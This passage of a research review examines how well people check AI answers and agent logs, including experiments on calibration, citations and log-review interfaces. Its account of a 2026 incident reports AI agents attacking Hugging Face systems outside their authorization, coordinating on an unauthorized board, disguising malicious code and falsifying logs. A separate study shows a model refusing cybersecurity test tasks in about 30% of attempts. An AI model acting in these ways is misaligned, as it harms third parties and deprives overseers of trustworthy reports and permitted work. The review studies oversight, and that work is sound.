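One could object that participants had good reason to believe GPT-4, since the researchers had told them it was usually right. If a source is right three times out of four, someone who knows nothing about surgery should be about 75% confident in each of its answers, including the wrong ones.

That justifies the jump after participants read the answer. But they already knew about GPT-4's record before they did the research, so only the research itself could justify the second rise, which came afterward. For a rough comparison, a longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports that ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time.

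Suppose a participant starts out 75% confident in GPT-4's answer and then does research that is right 73% of the time, independently of GPT-4's mistakes. She should be 89% confident in GPT-4's answer when her research agrees with it and 53% confident when it disagrees. Her average confidence in the answers GPT-4 got right would rise from 75% to 79%. For the wrong answers, it would fall to 62%, because her research would usually disagree with them.

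The real fall should be smaller, since questions that misled GPT-4 were probably hard for people too. The ten people were also a small group outside the randomized experiment, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. But if a calibrated person weighs new evidence correctly, her average confidence in wrong answers can't rise.

However, participants may not have been calibrated when they started the research. The table suggests they were only about 70% confident in GPT-4 after reading its answers, which would have been slightly too cautious, so some of the later rise may have corrected this. The objection therefore accounts for the first rise and possibly part of the second.

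Participants' notes suggest that the rest came from finding nothing against the answer, which many gave as their reason for becoming more confident. One of them, who had accepted a wrong answer about surgery or a similar subject, wrote that there was nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". How much this kind of clean check should raise confidence depends on the detection rate. If the research would expose half of GPT-4's wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 86%. If it would expose only a tenth, confidence should rise to 77%.

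The detection rate was probably low, because participants were amateurs in difficult fields. The list of research questions was of limited help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the listed suggestions would lead a nonexpert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had labeled high priority, the figure was 55%. A participant could diligently follow several suggestions and find that everything matched GPT-4's answer, without ever checking the part that was wrong.

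Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports existing beliefs. This fits the results, but people without this bias could behave similarly if they couldn't understand the evidence they found. One participant found a legal question so hard to follow that they felt they had to lean towards the AI's answer. Lack of effort seems less likely, because a second wave of participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in wrong answers.

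Experts checking answers in their own field might do much better. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for an amateur to find.

### Questioning the AI instead

In an earlier experiment in the same project, people had less time and no web access. Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes per question. The researchers had already recorded the model's direct answer to each question, and 75% of these answers were right. After the conversations, participants' confidence in these answers had risen from 53% to 81%, but only 71% of their own final answers were right.

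Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their accuracy over all questions wasn't detectably better, and their Brier score, which measures the error in their stated probabilities, was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). When a model is right three times out of four, doubting all its answers more helps to catch its errors but also lowers confidence in its many right answers. A company that mainly wants to catch errors might still prefer these reviewers.

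People may gain from working with an AI even if they don't check its answers well. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people took an average of 4.5 turns on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They suspect people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This would raise accuracy without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning, and the benefit would disappear once the model could correctly answer every question the person could.

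Hard questions also take longer to discuss, so the number of turns alone doesn't prove that people used this strategy. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, in which people answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to finish. Its absence is consistent with the explanation, because people couldn't rely on their own knowledge in that task.

### When an AI helps with the checking

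An AI can also help people judge a question or another AI's behavior. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, and others required judgments such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers counted the most common answer as the group's.

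In one condition, people had no help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short justification. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
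| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

The arrows run from people's accuracy without help to their accuracy with it. With help, people agreed with the model more often, so they were right more often when it was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. These two large changes nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The model's answers here come from a separate test of Sonnet or Gemini, so they may occasionally differ from the advice a particular person saw.

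The change matters more to a manager who relies on human approval than the overall figures suggest. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. If every question had two possible answers, the group's agreement would raise the chance that Sonnet's answer was right to about 69% when people had no help, but only to about 66% when they had seen Sonnet's suggestions. These figures are only illustrative, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers. People who have seen the AI's reasoning are a less independent check on it, so their approval should give a manager less confidence.

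Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. People saw Sonnet's suggestions in random order, without its ranking or confidence. But when its top-ranked suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The justifications may have revealed which suggestion Sonnet ranked first, or people may have tended to choose the same wrong answers as Sonnet on their own.

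On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reading its answers and deciding whether to change them. Gemini's method should have directed their effort to the parts where it was unsure. In one example, Gemini divided a choice between two chatbot replies into several questions, and its answers to nearly all of them favored the same reply. A person working through them could feel they had examined the choice from several sides, although they had mostly read one model's opinion several times.

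### How confident the helped raters were

Raters stated their confidence on a five-point scale. Shi and colleagues report that raters who received Gemini's smaller questions were more confident than those without help. They don't compare confidence in right and wrong answers, so this result doesn't show whether raters' calibration got better or worse.

They tested whether confidence could help decide whose answer to use. Their rule kept the AI's answer unless the person's confidence, after statistical rescaling, was higher than the AI's. People who had Gemini's help were more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often. Combining their answers with the AI's was 0.5 points less accurate than combining unaided people's answers with the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra confidence therefore didn't noticeably help the rule find questions that the person got right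 and the AI got wrong.

AI help can also lead people to a wrong answer while making them less confident. One deception question concerned an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The reference answer was that the report wasn't deceptive. Three people without help answered correctly, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which argued more strongly for calling the report deceptive. All three chose that answer, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%, so they over-relied on Sonnet despite their doubts. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

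Shi and colleagues call the comparisons between conditions observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The two AI helpers also worked without web search, while the benchmark models could use it on two of the eight question sets, and nobody recorded whether people without help looked things up. On one set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and these differences in access to information may explain some of that gap.

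The averages also don't show that help worked in some cases. On questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On detailed plans for a household robot, people recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's questions. Both kinds of help made people better at recognizing safe plans, so a reviewer mainly concerned about false alarms might still want them.

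### Citations that most readers didn't check

Many AI systems attach sources to their answers so that readers can check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing and rated how much they trusted the answers, from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got citations to relevant websites, while others got citations taken from earlier participants' questions, which usually had nothing to do with the answer.

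People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. A link to an unrelated page is no reason to believe an answer, so at least the trust added by random citations was unwarranted.

Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets until the reader moved the mouse over it and saw the web address, so random and relevant citations looked alike to anyone who didn't do this. People checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked any. The lower trust in answers with random citations presumably came mostly from people who noticed that the addresses didn't fit.

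People also had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Their doubts may have come first, because they chose which answers to check. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source, and would probably have given it a low rating without checking. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting somebody means not monitoring them. Checking may also have lowered trust when people found that a source was irrelevant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign which answers each person checks.

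Even then, lower trust wouldn't necessarily be better calibrated. The experiment recorded trust rather than a probability that the answer was right, and its analysis didn't compare trust with whether the answers were correct.

An engineer who sees a source beside every claim may feel surer of all of them because she knows she could check any of them. This is partly sensible if she knows that the AI took its claims from those sources. But being able to check the claims doesn't increase the number she has checked, and the links look just as convincing when the pages don't support the claims.

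### Longer explanations and missing steps

Steyvers and colleagues, who measured the calibration gap between people and language models, also varied the length of the models' explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Taking an AI's advice can also raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In one experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. In another, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see AI advice. Those who saw it became more confident both in the AI and in their own planning. Because they hadn't chosen to see the advice, the increase can't simply be due to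 confident people seeking it out.

The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who chose to get advice, or who relied on it heavily, wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. They had been warned that the AI could make mistakes, and they could win $10 for writing the most complete plan in each scenario.

A reviewer who checked such a plan step by step could easily miss the gap too, just as the engineer could check 40 correct steps without noticing that the agent never touched the refund code. To find it, she would have to compare the plan with her own idea of what the event requires.

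## What happens when people review the log of an AI agent?

An AI agent's log, unlike a short answer, is often too long to read in full, and even reading every step wouldn't show an engineer what the agent left out. Researchers have watched people review agents' work on the web, and some organizations have described how they handle logs that nobody has time to read.

### Why a log is harder to check than an answer

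Agent logs are hard to review partly because they are long. When the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on cybersecurity tasks, most of the logs contained 100 to 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words.

Much of a log can be repetitive. Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, presents the same work as a step in a plan, a description of an action, a summary of several actions and often a screenshot. Nine of the 12 people in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found such material frustratingly wordy or repetitive. Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If the plan, the description and the summary all mention an official price list, the reviewer has read three statements by the agent, which only the screenshot can confirm. Because the agent writes much of the text in its log, a reviewer who checks the final summary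 against the log may still be reading the agent's own account.

Omissions are harder still, because an agent that overlooks half of a website leaves no step in which it does so.

Some wrong steps also look normal. In one experiment in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, agents looked up molecular energies to answer chemistry questions, and the researchers corrupted about 15% of the tool results. The agents used the corrupted value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and they repeated a corrupted lookup only twice in 718 cases. A reviewer would see an ordinary lookup followed by ordinary arithmetic, with no sign of doubt to prompt a closer look.

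### Running three tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might when they delegate work to an agent and do something else meanwhile. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both person and agent. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

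| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a cooking website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in general. But even though the researchers judged the results generously, participants accepted many that were wrong.

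In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant had read the right line, but it doesn't count as examined because they didn't check it against the cart.

Most of the incorrect recipe lists were wrong because the agent didn't scroll down to read the website's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough", so people sometimes accept an error they have noticed.

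The aquarium task depended on assumptions. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Anyone who came back later would have had to find it among all the other steps.

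Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some checked further only if it seemed wrong. Others had doubts but didn't follow up on them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether this participant was overconfident or didn't care enough to check.

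### When the process looks reasonable

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text described the result and linked its claims to screenshots. A list showed the requirements for a correct result, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. The full log was always available. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed in the log that it had met a requirement, the list showed a check mark.

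| Summary | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The difference between 39% and 65% is only six correct judgments (9 and 15 out of 23). Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants spent about a third longer with the list of requirements and consulted the full log more often (eight times, versus four with the flowchart and two with the text). The extra time and checking may have helped them more than the list itself.

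Six of the 12 participants explained at least once that they had accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Four pointed to the evidence they were shown, much as the readers of ChatGPT's answers trusted those with citations. One of the four wrote that they could see the information they would have relied on themselves.

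A sensible process is some evidence of a right result, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose half of an agent's results are wrong, and its process looks sensible in 95% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the result only from 50% to 54%. Like the students who judged coins, she will be too confident if she overlooks how often wrong results also come from a sensible process.

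Leaving out the process caused other problems. Participants used the process to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. Another said that the list of requirements left the context "very torn apart". An overview of the process can reveal a missing step, but not that the agent misread a page during an appropriate step.

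Six participants also believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. For example, some people didn't view all the screenshots when several supported one claim.

### Finding errors faster without finding more

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the matching text and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary log display. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. The table's counts of results caught and accepted are calculated from the published averages.

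| | Ordinary log display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that participants had rejected with the ordinary display.

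The new interface had a larger effect on reviewers' confidence, which stopped distinguishing right results from wrong ones. People who accepted a wrong result were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one with the ordinary display, but slightly more confident with the new interface. Across all accepted results, average confidence rose only from about 4.6 to 4.7, and the share that were right rose only from 67% to 69%. A manager who rechecked the accepted results that reviewers felt least sure about would probably have found some errors under the ordinary display, but could have done no better than chance under the new one.

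All of these results are uncertain because only 12 people took part. The researchers report each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Difference between the new interface and the ordinary display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in all judgments | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
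| Confidence when accepting a right result | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The time saved when people caught an error has a *g* of −0.65, but its interval also includes zero, with an upper limit of 0.12. Only the interval for the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted results excludes zero, and only barely. That result compares 11 judgments with 11 others, and one participant could have supplied two of the 11. The researchers also made several comparisons, which increases the chance that one stands out by luck. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is too weak to establish that such interfaces make people overconfident.

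Like the spreadsheet builders' ratings, these ratings can't be converted into probabilities. They also applied to the judgment as a whole, and participants gave no separate rating for the parts of the log they had skipped.

The interface showed a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, including those it hadn't. One participant complained that a mark made the system seem "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks contributed to the rise, if it is real, but they didn't test an interface without them. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out accuracy between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors.

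### Checking the clear parts

Nine of the 12 people in the third study checked parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations. Four checked whether the screenshots matched the agent's text. Participants often made these checks correctly but missed an error elsewhere in the process.

Reviewers are drawn to calculations because they can check them quickly, but calculations may be the parts least likely to be wrong. In the aquarium task, a reviewer could confirm that the agent had multiplied the ticket prices correctly even though it had guessed one of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a result contains an error, and only a 5% chance that such an error is in the arithmetic. A perfect check of the arithmetic that finds nothing wrong raises the chance that the whole result is correct from 50% to only about 51%. The reviewer may reasonably be almost certain about the arithmetic, but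 risks becoming more confident in the rest of the result than the check justifies.

Checking the facts an agent states cannot show that its search was complete. One participant said they were "sort of trusting" that the agent had searched everywhere, but could check only whether particular facts were right. All 12 participants said on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, but being aware of possible omissions didn't give them a way to find what was missing.

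### Six days for 1,300 logs

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. For the report, two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

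The investigators had roughly 1,300 logs, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a log of only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At that length, reading all 1,300 would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 logs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a set is useful for reconstructing an attack, but it overrepresents agents that took part. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 logs that it had found by searching for the name of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

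To learn what the search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many logs had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This was a good test of how complete the collection was, but it doesn't show how much of the collection anybody read.

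AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They searched the logs for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was itself too much for people to check properly. The investigators checked what they could, but found individual passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. They write that in practice they had to defer to the AI agents "to a substantial extent".

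The AI agents made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated how concerning the behavior was. Both agents used the same model, so the second review was a poor check on the first.

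GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case in which it lied in its analysis but couldn't rule out that it had. Agents had falsified small parts of some logs, so even reading the logs in full might not have shown exactly what happened.

### How the investigators qualified their conclusions

The investigators were more confident in some findings than in others. An AI agent classified the motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack and concluded that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their test. METR reports this number but warns that nobody had time to inspect the classifications in detail.

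Another AI search of all the logs looked for agents that had considered alerting a human. It produced ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. Checking the hits removed false alarms but couldn't reveal cases that the search had missed. Even if the search found only half of the real cases, there would be just six to 12 among more than 1,000 agents, so it is fairly safe to conclude that agents rarely considered alerting a human. A claim that something never happened would be much weaker. METR similarly says that its searches for deception can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

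Some findings rested on small samples. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from one especially influential agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

The investigators also substantially revised their report after each return visit, as they saw more material. They had taken a word that appeared often in the messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Even so, they remained less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors and written better-calibrated summaries, but nobody could have done such a review in six days.

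This account shows how careful professionals can describe a partial review, but not how accurate their confidence was, because nobody has a complete, independent reading of the logs to compare it with.

### Reading a few logs and searching the rest

The UK AI Security Institute had more time and a simpler question, which was whether the share of tasks that each AI model solved was a fair measure of its ability. It had collected 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times.

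Its researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that one model often refused to do the work. They then counted the messages in every log and found that about 30% of this model's logs were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same refusal. The model hadn't engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. This would not have been visible from the share of tasks solved, because refusals and genuine failures both count as unsolved.

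The researchers learned what to look for by reading a few logs, then ran a simple count across all of them. For behavior that was harder to count, such as gradually giving up, they had another AI model, GPT-4.1, label messages in a subset of the logs. It was more reliable when it read one message at a time than a whole log at once. The researchers spot-checked both messages it had flagged and messages it had not, so they had some chance of noticing what it missed.

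Their coverage was therefore complete for the length of the logs, partial for giving up, and close to zero for any problem that nobody had noticed in the first sample or thought to search for. The researchers acknowledge that a better procedure would have included a sample that put a statistical limit on how common a problem could be. For example, if they had read 60 random logs without finding a particular fault, the 95% upper limit on its frequency would have been about 5%. That limit would still allow for about 300 affected logs among the 6,390, and it assumes that the readers would have recognized the fault.

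### Confirming all the labels in one step

A reviewer may also start from labels that a program has attached to each log. In the main experiment in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. A program labeled whether the answer was right, whether the agent had recovered from a calculator error and whether it had checked its work. One author reviewed 90 of the 180 logs from a pilot run. The author chose which logs to review, partly by following the program's flags, and could see its labels during the review. For 67 of the 90, the author confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately.

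The study's two independent reviewers labeled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing the program's labels. The table shows how often each agreed with the program on the logs where a comparison was possible.

| Question | Author who saw the labels | Two people who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer right? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from a calculator error? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 |
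| Did the agent check its work? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 and 27 of 40 |

All 67 agreements about the final answer came from the one-step confirmations. Alone, they are weak evidence, because a reviewer who accepted the labels without reading the logs would also have agreed every time. The independent reviewers' judgments make it likely that these labels were right, though the question was easy because reviewers could see the correct answers.

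On the other two questions, the independent reviewers, who couldn't see the labels, agreed with the program somewhat less often than the author, who could. The visible labels may have influenced the author, but other differences could also explain the gap. The author and the independent reviewers looked at different selections of logs, and the researchers had improved the program's rule for recoveries using some of the logs the author reviewed.

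## How can confidence in unexamined parts be measured?

Most of the experiments described so far recorded one rating for a whole answer or log. Such a rating mixes a reviewer's confidence in the parts she checked with her confidence in the rest. To separate the two, researchers need to know what she believes about each part, which parts she examined and which parts are wrong. No single method provides all of this, so they would have to combine several.

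### Asking about each part

Researchers can start by asking the reviewer, before she learns the outcome, how likely each part is to be right and how likely the whole output is. Few engineers would state 40 probabilities for a log of 40 steps, but they could answer for groups of steps. If an engineer never opened 20 of the steps, researchers could ask her how many of those 20 she expects to be wrong and how likely it is that all 20 are right.

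Measuring a reviewer's confidence in 20 unexamined steps requires asking both how many she expects to be wrong and how likely she thinks it is that all 20 are right, because the first answer doesn't determine the second. A reviewer who expects one wrong step on average may be sure that exactly one is wrong, which leaves no chance that all 20 are right. Or she may see a 10% chance that the agent got ten steps wrong and a 90% chance that it got all 20 right.

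The reviewer's answers must also be consistent with each other. If she gives each of the 20 steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right must lie between 80% (if errors never occur together) and 99% (if they always do). She can therefore answer 95% only if she thinks errors tend to occur together, and an answer of 60% would contradict what she said about the individual steps.

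Researchers can then compare her answers with the truth, using the Brier score or a simple average, separately for steps she examined, skimmed and never opened. Skimmed steps need their own group because she may trust them almost as much as the ones she checked. Suppose reviewers are on average 97% confident in examined steps, 95% in skimmed ones and 88% in unopened ones, and the shares that are actually correct are 96%, 88% and 88%. Nearly all of their overconfidence is about the skimmed steps. If each log had eight examined steps, 12 skimmed and 20 unopened, an average over all 40 would show overconfidence of only about two points.

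This method takes a lot of work because somebody has to establish whether every part is right, including the parts that reviewers normally skip. It also requires many logs. Errors in the same log tend to cluster, so 20 unopened steps from one log may provide little more information than a single observation. With 100 independent observations, researchers could measure a true frequency near 90% only to within about six percentage points.

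Asking reviewers about the parts they haven't examined can also change their confidence. When Brenner and colleagues had students rate the unseen side of a lawsuit, the students' predictions became less one-sided. An engineer who has to state her confidence in 20 unopened steps of a log may likewise think about them for the first time. Researchers could check for this by asking some reviewers only about the whole log and others about the parts first, then comparing the two groups' confidence in the whole.

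### Recording what the reviewer opened

People remember poorly where they looked, so recording what they examined is better than asking them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how people verify a language model's answers, used both methods. Participants said whether they had relied on the AI, the links it supplied or their own web search, while the software counted their link clicks and searches. How the AI presented its uncertainty affected both measures.

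Recorded checking of references can be very low. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked how people used the references in several AI chat systems. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over references at a rate of about 22% and clicking on them at a rate of about 12%, yet satisfaction stayed high on most systems. By contrast, in a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verified AI output. This gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the two studies had different participants and people can verify an answer without clicking on its references.

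A record of opened steps can overstate coverage, because a reviewer can open a step without checking it. Time on screen helps a little. Nobody reads 200 lines of output in two seconds, but if a step stays open for ten minutes, the engineer may have been away from her desk. An eye tracker would show that she was away, but not whether she understood what she looked at (most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla in the scans had looked straight at it).

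The record can also understate coverage if the engineer checks a step in another window or already knows the answer. Many participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked an agent's work by doing the task themselves in the browser. A count of opened log steps would have missed those checks. A reasonable rule, set before the data are collected, would count a step as examined if she opened both the step and its evidence, and as skimmed if she opened only the step.

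### Planting errors

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer notices in the steps she examines by planting errors and counting how many she finds. Even a perfect record of which steps she examined doesn't show this.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos, changing some scores by at least two points. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each aspect, rated their agreement from 1 to 5 and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong but had not told them about the planted errors.

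An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%).

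If 10% of the AI's scores were wrong and experts performed at these rates, a score that an expert didn't object to would still have a 6.5% chance of being wrong. A manager who assumed that the expert had removed nearly all the errors would be too confident.

The experts rarely revised their own ratings, changing 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own. An expert who has already rated an aspect correctly has no reason to change that rating after rejecting a bad score, so revisions are a poor measure of detection. Researchers should ask about agreement or confidence directly.

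The experts had watched every video, so the 44% is a detection rate for work they had examined. To learn about a partial review, researchers would have to plant errors throughout the output and record which parts the reviewer opened. Suppose they plant 20 errors at random in logs that an engineer is reviewing. She finds six of the eight in the steps she examined and none of the 12 in the steps she didn't open. Her detection rate is 30% overall but 75% in the steps she examined, so she misses most of the errors because she didn't open the steps that contained them. Eight errors is a small sample, though, and her true rate in the steps she examined could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

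Lijo combined the two measurements in his test of an AI reviewer. The reviewer caught 0% of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Nine lookups covered everything, so the reviewer caught about half the errors with a third of the coverage. A similar test of human reviewers would show what share of errors they catch in a partial check, but not what share they think they catch.

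A known detection rate also makes it possible to correct a reviewer's count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a standard correction, which in this report's terms is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

Here *r* is the share of items she flags, *f* is her false-alarm rate, *d* is her detection rate and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated share of items that are wrong. Suppose she performs like the teaching experts and flags 12% of the items. The estimate is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.44 − 0.10), or about 6%. About 9.4 of those 12 percentage points would then be false alarms, so nearly four in five flagged items are probably fine.

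The correction fails when the reviewer flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero or negative whatever her detection rate. In *Catching One in Five*, an AI judge reported no defects in a set of conversations where people had confirmed 23. A reviewer who finds no errors can still use her detection rate to adjust the upper limit on the error rate. After 20 random checks with no errors found, a detection rate of 44% would raise that limit from 13.9% to about 32%.

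### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A detection rate from planted errors applies to real errors only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find. Many airports face this problem when they use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. They judge a security officer's performance by the share of these pictures the officer catches.

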